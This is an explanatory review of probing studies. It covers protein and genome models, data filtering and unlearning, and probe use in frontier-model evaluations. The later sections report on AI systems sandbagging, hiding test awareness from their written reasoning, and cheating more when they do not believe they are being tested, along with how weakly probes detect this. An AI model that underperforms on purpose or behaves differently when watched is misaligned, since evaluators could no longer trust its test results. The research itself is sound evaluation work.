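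To see what had changed, the researchers ran the biographies through the trained models and used probes to predict each fact from the activations at several points in the text. When the models had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. These models had apparently tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than to the person. When the models had been trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

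A model can store a fact without linking it to the name of its subject. The model can then recite the fact when a prompt recreates the original text, but a question that gives only the name fails, and so does a probe of the model's representation at the name. The failed probe would wrongly suggest that the model had never learned the fact.

Mixing questions into the training data also helped, even without more varied text. Models trained on one biography per person, mixed with questions about half of the people, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest. Adding the questions only after the models had trained on the biographies was too late to change how they stored the facts.

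### Dependencies that no answer needs

In a companion study, *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for a model that works out more than its answers require. They trained a model of GPT-2's size on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a classroom. If a problem defines $X = 3 + 2$, $E = 3 + X$ and $Y = X + 2$ and asks for $Y$, the worked solution in the training data calculates $X$ and $Y$ without mentioning $E$. The trained model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and almost never included an unnecessary step.

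The probes tested whether the model encodes which quantities depend on which others. They were right at least 97.8% of the time even for quantities that the solution didn't need, and did much better than probes on a network with random weights. In the example, the model would encode that $E$ depends on $X$. The study does not show that the model also computes the value of $E$.

Ye and colleagues describe this as possibly the first evidence of a language model learning skills beyond those it needs to fit its training data. But when the question comes at the end of a problem, working out all the dependencies in advance is useful because any of them might matter. Problems that start with the question provide better evidence, and the probes did about as well on them. Shared weights are a likely reason; Rofin and colleagues identified them as a source of such by-products.

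The probing method leaves some doubt about when the model works out the dependency between two quantities. To test a pair, the researchers added the names of both quantities to the end of the problem, ran the frozen model over the text and read the last activation. They also let the probe make small adjustments to how the model receives its input. The model could therefore have worked out the dependency only while processing the added names.

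On altered problems, the model sometimes reached the right answer but calculated a quantity it didn't need. A probe that predicted whether a quantity was necessary was correct for only about 17–49% of these unneeded quantities, compared with at least 89% overall. In most of these cases, the activations contained the same error as the written solution, so the probe had no better answer to recover.

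## Capabilities that developers tried to remove

Developers can try to remove a capability by filtering the relevant material out of the training data, or by unlearning, which is further training meant to erase something the model has already learned. An evaluator knows what should be absent from these models, so they are a good test for probing.

To fit a probe, researchers need labelled examples of the capability the developer removed, and those labels reintroduce some of it. A probe could therefore score well on a model that has no trace of the capability. To check for this, researchers need a second model for comparison that certainly lacks the capability, and preferably a third that certainly has it.

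### Contacts in protein models

Some of the best filtering experiments use models of biological sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of twenty. The chain folds, so amino acids far apart in the string can end up side by side. Two amino acids form a contact if they lie within about 8 ångströms (just under a millionth of a millimetre) of each other. Protein language models train only on these strings, by filling in letters that researchers have hidden.

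Representing contacts is useful to such a model because of how proteins evolve. When a mutation changes one of two touching amino acids, the protein may keep working only if the other changes too. Letters at the two positions therefore vary together across related proteins, and a model can predict a hidden letter better by using the letter at the contact partner's position. *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) reports that one attention head placed 63.2% of its attention on contacts, although only 1.3% of all pairs of amino acids are contacts. *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models* reports a figure of up to 95.8% for a newer model, ESM2-3B.

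Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, turned this attention into a predictor. Their probe is a weighted sum of the attention from all heads, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. For a protein of $L$ amino acids, they took the probe's $L$ most confident guesses among pairs at least 24 positions apart and counted how many were real contacts:

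| Model and method | Proteins with known structure used for fitting | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-1b, fitted weights | 20 | 41.1% |
| ESM-1b, fitted weights | 1 | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the ten best heads | 20, only to choose the heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1 with 6 layers, fitted weights | 20 | 13.2% |
| TAPE, fitted weights | 20 | 11.2% |
| Gremlin, a classical method that compares related proteins | 0 | 39.3% |

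The probe evidently learned very little from the labels. A single labelled protein was nearly enough, though the result varied a good deal with the choice of protein. The same probe with the same labels did badly on weaker models. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) used no labels in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They changed each letter of a protein in turn and recorded how much this changed the model's predictions at every other position. Pairs of positions that strongly affected each other were usually contacts. On their benchmark, 80% of the top guesses were right, compared with 67% for a classical method and 87% for a predictor trained on known structures.

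The contacts come from the model, but that doesn't show what it has learned about folding. Zhang and colleagues hid an entire protein except for two short segments that touch, then revealed more letters. Revealing letters next to the segments was about three times as effective at restoring the predicted contact as revealing the same number at random. In one protein, the contact was missing with 13 neighbours revealed on each side and fully present with 14. This suggests that the model has stored statistics about pairs of short motifs and doesn't need to recognise the whole protein or work out the physics.

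In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) renamed all twenty amino acids consistently, as in a simple cipher. A classical method predicted exactly the same contacts, because the positions still varied together as before. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original predictions, but 65.5% when amino acids were renamed only within chemically similar groups. Batra and Keluskar conclude that high precision doesn't prove that a model computes contacts from how positions vary together. The result is weaker evidence against ESM-2, which reads one protein at a time and has to rely on statistics it stored under the usual letters, than against MSA Transformer, which receives the related proteins as input and still kept only 14.7%.

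If the motifs are common to many kinds of protein, a model could predict contacts in a family that its developers filtered out of the training data. But Thorstenson (2026) found in *Protein contacts are already in the attention* that precision fell by 30 to 36 points on newer proteins with no close relatives in the training data. Some of that drop may be because the newer proteins are harder to predict, but the rest would mean that the models depend on having seen relatives, which filtering would remove.

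### The filtered genome model

Evo 2 is a genome model trained to predict the next letter of DNA. To limit misuse, its developers did not train it on the genomes of viruses that infect humans or other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter version still encodes how mutations affect these viruses' proteins.

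Wei and colleagues used published laboratory measurements for thousands of mutations. They first ranked the mutations by the probability Evo 2 gives each mutated sequence. They then fitted a linear probe to 400 mutations from each of 14 datasets and tested it on the remaining 148,505. For comparison, they fitted the same probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model. The score is the Spearman correlation between two rankings, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated.

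| Ranking | Labelled mutations used for fitting | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's own output | 0 | 0.034 |
| Probe on the text model | 5,600 | about 0.10 |
| Probe on Evo 2 | 5,600 | 0.159 |

The first figure comes from a slightly larger collection of 16 datasets, but Evo 2's output also did badly on the probe's test set. Wei and colleagues conclude that the probe reveals knowledge already encoded in the model. They point out that the probe's score of 0.159 is comparable to that of ESM-2, a protein model trained without the filter. However, ESM-2 was scored on its output alone, with no labelled mutations, which gives the probe an advantage in this comparison.

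The text model is the better baseline. Wei and colleagues report that Evo 2 beat it by 52.8%, so the text model scored 0.104 (0.159 / 1.528). A model with no genome training therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement from 0.034 to 0.159. It can't have had any information about these mutations, so the probe must have learned from the labels. That would not be difficult, because the training and test mutations come from the same proteins. A probe might learn that changes in one region of a protein are usually harmful and apply this to other changes in the same region.

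That leaves a margin of about 0.055 to explain. Evo 2 may have learned something from other organisms that also holds for viruses, or its activations may simply be a more convenient record of a DNA sequence, since a text model splits DNA into irregular chunks. Running the probe on Evo 2 with random weights would help distinguish these explanations, and earlier results in genomics are a reason to take that control seriously. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) cites work in which randomly initialised models matched or beat trained ones at finding enhancers, the stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) cites a similar finding from this year. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) offers the explanation that missing DNA letters are so hard to predict that models learn little about how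 letters relate to one another. None of this work settles the question for Evo 2.

A stricter test would also keep some viruses out of the probe's training set entirely. If the probe could still rank their mutations, that ability could not come from training on labels for those proteins.

Wei and colleagues call the correlations "modest" and write that the model's capabilities in this area are limited and not readily exploitable.

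### The same model with and without the filter

Nobody outside the developers can say how Evo 2 would have scored without its filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own protein models from scratch. They used the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained each size both with and without viral proteins. They kept everything else the same, so any difference between two models of the same size comes from the filter.

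The largest filtered model scored 0.124 lower in correlation than its unfiltered counterpart when predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. On other proteins, the two were nearly equal. Filtering mattered more in larger models because the unfiltered ones gained more from their size. From the smallest model to the largest, correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. A single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss from filtering, and performance on some other families barely dropped.

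These scores come from the models' outputs, but Maiwald and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the attention of each frozen model to predict contacts, the places where parts of a protein touch. On viral proteins, filtering lowered the probe's precision by 1.6 points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion. These losses are statistically clear but small. The models trained without viral proteins still encoded most of the information about viral protein contacts that the unfiltered models did.

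Here the probe probably did find something the model had learned. Rao and colleagues had shown that this kind of probe takes little from its labels, and the idea of motifs shared between families explains how the information could be there. The filter in this comparison also left in non-viral relatives of viral proteins, which may have supplied some of it. What survived is general knowledge about proteins that happens to apply to viruses. Its presence doesn't mean that the filter let viral data through, and it doesn't mean that the model can do everything its twin can, as the scores for mutations make plain. (The two losses are in different units, so they don't show which ability suffered more.)

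### Filtering text

Filtering has worked better in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on all the data and some without documents about biology that could be misused. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a trained classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter version dropped 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

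Language models trained on data filtered to remove a subject withstood more than ten times as much further training on that subject as models given safeguards only after training. Maiwald and colleagues, by contrast, found their protein filter moderately effective but not durable. Even in language models, filtering is durable only compared with other safeguards, and its durability has limits.

The difference may come partly from the kind of knowledge removed. A model that never reads about a particular experiment has little from which to infer its result, whereas viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all other proteins. The studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested what their models answered and how they responded to further training, but did not probe for the missing facts. The models they released would suit a probing study because each filtered model has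 an unfiltered counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training.

Even perfect filtering of the training data only prevents a model from storing the withheld information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use that information when it appeared in the prompt.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the world of Harry Potter by training it further on text in which generic words replaced the distinctive ones. They then gave it the beginnings of passages about that world and had GPT-4 rate how much its continuations revealed about the books. The rating fell by 77%.

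Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the same model with 1,239 trivia questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. They fitted probes at every layer of the altered and original models. Probes trained with labels were equally accurate on the two models when the wrong answers were easy to dismiss, but the altered model's probes did slightly worse when the wrong answers were more plausible.

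Equal scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the labels may have taught the probes what a right answer tends to look like, and the probes would then do equally well on both models. Lynch and colleagues also used contrast-consistent search, which trains its probes without labels. On easy questions it again did about as well on the altered model as on the original, though less consistently across layers. On hard questions it did barely as well as the models' own answers. Testing a probe on a model never trained on text about Harry Potter would show how much of the score comes from the questions themselves, but such a model is hard to find because the books are so widely available on the web.

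In this case the models' answers are more informative than the probes. The altered model did nearly as well as the original on the two-choice questions and slightly better when it had to write short answers, so direct questions could still draw out much of the knowledge. The further training had mostly stopped the model from producing Harry Potter's vocabulary unprompted, which is what the original test measured.

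### Probing several unlearning methods

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) reports a broader set of measurements. It starts with a proof that a model can keep information in its activations while hiding it completely from its output. Adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the output probabilities unchanged. For two words, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 5 and 4. If moving along a direction in activation space raises all the scores equally, information encoded along that direction doesn't affect the output, but a probe can still read it. The proof doesn't show that unlearning methods cause this.

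The researchers applied several methods to three collections: questions about invented authors, news articles, and the same kind of biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues used. The researchers' probe is a copy of the model's output layer, retrained at each layer to write out the answer in words rather than choose between labels. They trained it on 80% of the questions whose answers the model should have forgotten and tested it on the other 20%.

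In most cases the probes recovered more than the models' output revealed. On one question about a news story, a model treated with the unlearning method NPO answered 2004, while the probe three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005. The contrast was clearest for the wording of the articles. The original model scored 56.3 for reproducing it and three of the unlearned models scored 0.3 or less, but probes still recovered a substantial part of the text from several layers.

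Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's activations. It had looked successful when tested with linear probes on multiple-choice questions, but the new probe recovered much of what it was meant to remove. Reisizadeh and colleagues infer that linear probes can miss what remains. This is plausible, because a model can fail a multiple-choice question if its ranking of a few symbols changes. However, the new probe can also learn far more from its labels than the earlier ones could, because the output layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights, even though the paper calls the probe lightweight.

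Some outputs also still contained the knowledge that developers had tried to remove. On questions about the news, the original model scored 63.7, and the models treated with existing methods still scored between 38.7 and 53.4. With 64 sampled answers per question, the leakage score was 96.4 for the original and at least 83.3 for the others. These models would therefore produce much of what the probes found if asked often enough, so it was not hidden knowledge in the strict sense.

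For the exact wording of an article, the probe probably learned little of the rest from its labels, because other articles would hardly teach it that wording, although common words in the right order also raise the score somewhat. The invented authors are harder to judge. The collection has 400 questions about 20 of them, so unless the split kept each author's questions together, the probe trained on some facts about a person and was tested on others. An author's birthplace, for example, could help it guess the language of the books.

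Because these authors are fictional, the control is easy to run. Researchers could train a fresh copy of the model on everything except the 20 authors and fit the same probe with the same 80% of the answers. If this probe scored as well as one fitted to an unlearned model, the labels would explain the result. If it scored much lower, the gap would measure what unlearning had left behind. The main results compare the unlearned models with the original, which shows how much there was to forget, but not with a model that never had the information.

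## What probes can tell an evaluator of a frontier model

It matters whether an altered model still contains a fact mostly because someone might extract it. Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable ones in existence, usually start by asking whether anyone with realistic skills, tools and time could get the model to perform a dangerous task.

### What an evaluation has to establish

Developers define their danger thresholds by tasks. OpenAI's announcement *path to astra*, published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes two ways a model could reach the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. It could find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Both involve what a complete system does over many steps.

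A model that succeeds on such a test has the capability, unless it saw the answer in training or found a way to cheat. Failure is less conclusive, because poor prompts, missing tools, refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) can all hide an ability. Evaluators call this problem under-elicitation, and it is their main worry because it makes a dangerous model look safe. The number of attempts also matters. A model that completes a task 2% of the time will almost always fail a single attempt, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

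Developers try to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, describes tests on several versions from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without safeguards. For many dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from any version. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound, according to a passage from the GPT-6 Astra card quoted in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. OpenAI finds these refusals with what it calls "probes", which may not be predictors trained on activations.

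Further training can bring out more of a model's capabilities than prompting can, but the results are harder to interpret. In a 2025 audit exercise, further training recovered performance that some models were withholding, but it also raised the scores of some honest models.

### Where system cards use internal evidence

Evaluators still base conclusions about dangerous capabilities on a model's behaviour. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The evidence comes from exercises with people and from automated tests.

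Anthropic used similar evidence for the next version, Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which experts worked with the model on research problems. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the higher threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it.

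OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations behind each threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Anthropic examines model internals for a different purpose. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the analyses of activations appear in the discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is, which covers how the model tends to behave. A check for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests follows. The main concern is test awareness, because a model that recognizes it is being tested might behave better than usual or conceal an ability.

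Reading what a model writes is not enough to detect whether it recognizes a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) recount a UK AI Security Institute finding about two Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% in Opus 4.5 to 2.3% in Opus 4.6.

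For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from a behavioural audit, and a judge scored the internal signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs connect to a concrete choice by the model, and 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

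A behavioural comparison can give a rough answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with stricter safeguards, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also measures the effect of telling a model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model's own suspicions.

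The Opus 4.6 system card comes closer to using a model's internals to answer a question about capability. Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of test awareness and then ran several tests, including one of biology knowledge. This seems like the right approach, because the researchers change the activations but still score the model on what it does.

### How well probes detect test awareness

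Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built each probe from the difference between average activations for testing and for deployment. With six training sets and 80 layers, they had 480 probes, one for each combination. The best had an AUROC of 0.829 on a set of test and deployment prompts. For later experiments they used another probe, which scored 0.816 but worked better on other datasets. The AUROC was 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters.

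These baselines are weak because none of them uses the words in the prompt. The researchers also picked the best layer for each training set by its score on the same collection, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

A probe for evaluation awareness may detect only that a prompt resembles a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports results for 35 open models probed on the same collection of prompts. The highest AUROC, 0.86, belonged to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has only about a billion parameters. Since such a small model scored highest, the score probably depends more on visible differences between the prompts than on sophisticated awareness.

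Nguyen and colleagues also tried to undo sandbagging. They told the model to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a few words about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, bringing accuracy back to about 51%. Features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, but one feature for Japanese emoticons recovered nearly 22%, so this gain may have little to do with test awareness. The probe experiment shifted one layer at a time, but *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports that changing behaviour takes strong shifts across several layers.

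### A model that marks its suspicions

Researchers rarely know which prompts a model has recognised as tests, so they can't check a probe properly. Donnelly and colleagues got round this by building a model organism, a model trained to have the property they wanted to study. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it not to mention tests or the symbol in its written reasoning.

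The symbol responded to what the prompt said about testing. On harmful requests from one collection, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default, in 94.3% when the prompt described an evaluation, and in none when the prompt ruled one out. This gave the researchers a label for each answer. They built every detection method on the original model, without using these labels, and tested whether it could predict the symbol from activations. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each method, read just before the model began to reason:

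| Method | Real user chats | Reasoning problems | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The linear probe performed at chance on EvalAwareBench and Triggers, two collections made to study test awareness. Its highest score, on the reasoning problems, is misleading because every problem begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The medians also overstate its performance, because the researchers chose the best of ten probes after seeing the results.

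One direction from earlier work steered the model but was useless for detection. On the user chats, shifting activations one way along it raised the rate of the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 0.9%. As a detector on the same chats, the direction scored 0.477. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a direction reveals a model's state just because it can be used to steer the model.

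The methods may have failed because the model recognises a test only after it starts reasoning, though later readings were near chance on the user chats and on Triggers. They may also have failed because the symbol is an imperfect label, since it tracks questions that look like exams and not requests with suspicious aims. Probes trained directly on the symbol might have done better, but an ordinary model provides no such labels, so Donnelly and colleagues tested the methods under the conditions an evaluator would face.

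### Predicting success before the answer

A more direct use of probes would be to predict whether a model is about to succeed. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, had models answer mathematics and programming questions, graded the answers, and trained probes on activations from the end of each prompt. These are the AUROCs for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, where the model's answer is the most common one in five attempts:

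| Reasoning effort | Correct answers | Wording of the question | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear probe closes 31% of the gap between the score from the wording alone and a perfect score at low effort, but only 14% at high effort. This makes sense if more of the outcome at high effort depends on reasoning the model has not yet done. The non-linear probe's 0.76 suggests that some of the signal remains in another form, although its scores vary too erratically for much confidence.

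On about 4,000 competition problems, the probes predicted how hard students had found each problem (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model succeeded (0.40 to 0.64). A success probe may therefore rely partly on general signs of difficulty. This would fit Ashuach and colleagues' finding that another model's activations usually predict a model's success about as well as its own do.

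For an evaluator, the larger problem is that researchers make the probe's labels by grading the model's answers. If the model was sandbagging at the time, the probe learns to predict sandbagging, so a probe trained this way can't replace the test. It could still save money by showing which questions deserve more attempts. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes in a similar way, to send each question to a suitable model, and matched the best single model on one mathematics collection at up to 70% lower cost.

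### A requirement is not an ability

Probes can also detect what a task requires, which an evaluator can easily mistake for what a model can do. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing such as arithmetic or comparison, and whether they change anything in the world. A request to look up this month's utility bills and pay the largest meets all three criteria.

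Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got all three labels right for 94.02% of 920 requests. The best predictor that used only the text scored 85.98%, so the probes failed on 57% fewer requests. On another 220 requests, whose wording pointed to a wrong label, the probes scored 60.45% and the best text predictor 38.64%. The model's activations evidently contain more information about these requirements than the obvious cues in the text do.

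When Choo and colleagues asked the model for the labels directly, it got all three right 68.04% of the time. They describe the information as "structured but silent". But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained four, so part of the gap between the probes' accuracy and the model's comes from the probes having more examples of the researchers' definitions. The gap was only 1.2 points for whether a request changes anything, where the rule depends on the verb.

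None of these figures measures whether the model could find the bills or pay them. Choo and colleagues did not test tool use, and a model with no access to a bank could still represent perfectly that a request calls for a payment. Similarly, if a probe detects that a dangerous request calls for advanced laboratory skills, the model may be able to recognise such requests without having those skills. It would also need to recognise them to refuse them.

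### Four possible results

Suppose we count a probe result as positive only if the probe clearly beats both a text baseline and the same probe on an untrained network, and a behavioural result as positive only if the model completes the task.

| Probe | Behaviour | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model can do the task. The behaviour alone establishes this, though the probe may help with monitoring. |
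| Positive | Negative | The activations contain relevant information. This is a reason to try harder to elicit the task, and no evidence yet that the model can do it. |
| Negative | Positive | The model can do the task and the probe missed whatever it relies on, so the probe's negative results elsewhere count for little. |
| Negative | Negative | Nobody has brought out the ability under the conditions tested. How much that means depends almost entirely on how thorough the elicitation was. |

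A probe is most useful when it detects a capability that the model's behaviour doesn't show. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, for example, switching the search back on usually brought out the winning move. But such a result can also be misleading, as much of the gain from probing Evo 2 seems to have been. Before spending weeks on elicitation, an evaluator should check how much headroom the probe had and whether the model's output scores already contain the supposedly hidden knowledge.

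Outside evaluators often can't run the probe themselves. Choo and colleagues point out that their method needs direct access to activations, so it works on models with public weights but not on those available only through their outputs. For most frontier models, an outsider depends on the developer to run the probe or grant deeper access.

### Why a negative probe shows little

A probe may miss information because it is at the wrong layer. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, the best layer for detecting test prompts was typically just before the middle of the network, and very few models had their best layer past the midpoint. Choo and colleagues found that the best layers for their three labels were the 7th, 14th and 16th of 32, so closely related properties of the same request can be easiest to detect at different depths. The information may also take a form that a linear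 probe can't read, as the non-linear probe's better score at high reasoning effort suggests.

Some capabilities have no labels. Nobody can collect examples of an attack that no one has devised, so the evaluator has to use a substitute, such as exam questions on the same subject. But a model might fail to encode the answers to those questions and still be able to carry out the attack, or the reverse.

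Skills spread over many steps are the hardest to probe. A model attacking a computer network may read files, run programs, take notes and revise its plan dozens of times. Much of the information it needs is in its notes or in a program's output, and it can look up facts it never stored, so no single activation has to contain the whole skill.

If a probe fails to find a capability, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the same probe succeeds on a similar model known to have it. Without that comparison, an evaluator can't tell whether the capability is absent or the probe is bad.

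### Methods that need no labels

Two of the methods that Donnelly and colleagues tested need no labelled examples of the property. The Jacobian Lens scores words by roughly how strongly an activation pushes the model towards them, using the average linear effect of the remaining layers. The researchers compared the scores of words about evaluation with those of words about deployment. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer.

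Such methods could help with two weaknesses of ordinary probes. They can't learn the answer from labels of the property, and they may suggest properties that no researcher thought to look for. An evaluator might query an oracle about a failed hacking attempt and learn that the model had apparently detected a flaw it never exploited. The evaluator could then change the prompt or the tools to test whether the model could exploit it.

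So far, probes can only give an evaluator leads to investigate. The lens had the best median in the test, 0.717, but researchers had to choose its word lists and needed the labels to find the best of its 22 versions. The oracle's extra training added little. The oracle reached 0.632, and the best of the same readings from the model without that training reached 0.580.

### Reporting a probe result

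A report that uses a probe as evidence about a frontier model should:

- Name the property, and say who or what supplied the labels and how many the probe received.
- Give the floor, chosen before anyone looked at the probe's score, and the ceiling if anyone can estimate it.
- Show the same probe on an untrained network and, where possible, on one model that lacks the capability and one that has it.
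- List every layer, position and type of probe the researchers tried, and say which data they used to choose among them.
- Test on new subjects and new wording, keeping related examples out of the training set.
- Compare the probe with the model's direct answers and with a predictor trained on its output scores.
- Describe any intervention, including its side effects and the result of an equally large shift in a random direction.
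- Describe the attempts at elicitation: the prompts, tools, number of tries and further training, and how the evaluators counted refusals.
- State whether the evidence shows that the information is decodable, that the model uses it, or that the model can perform the task.
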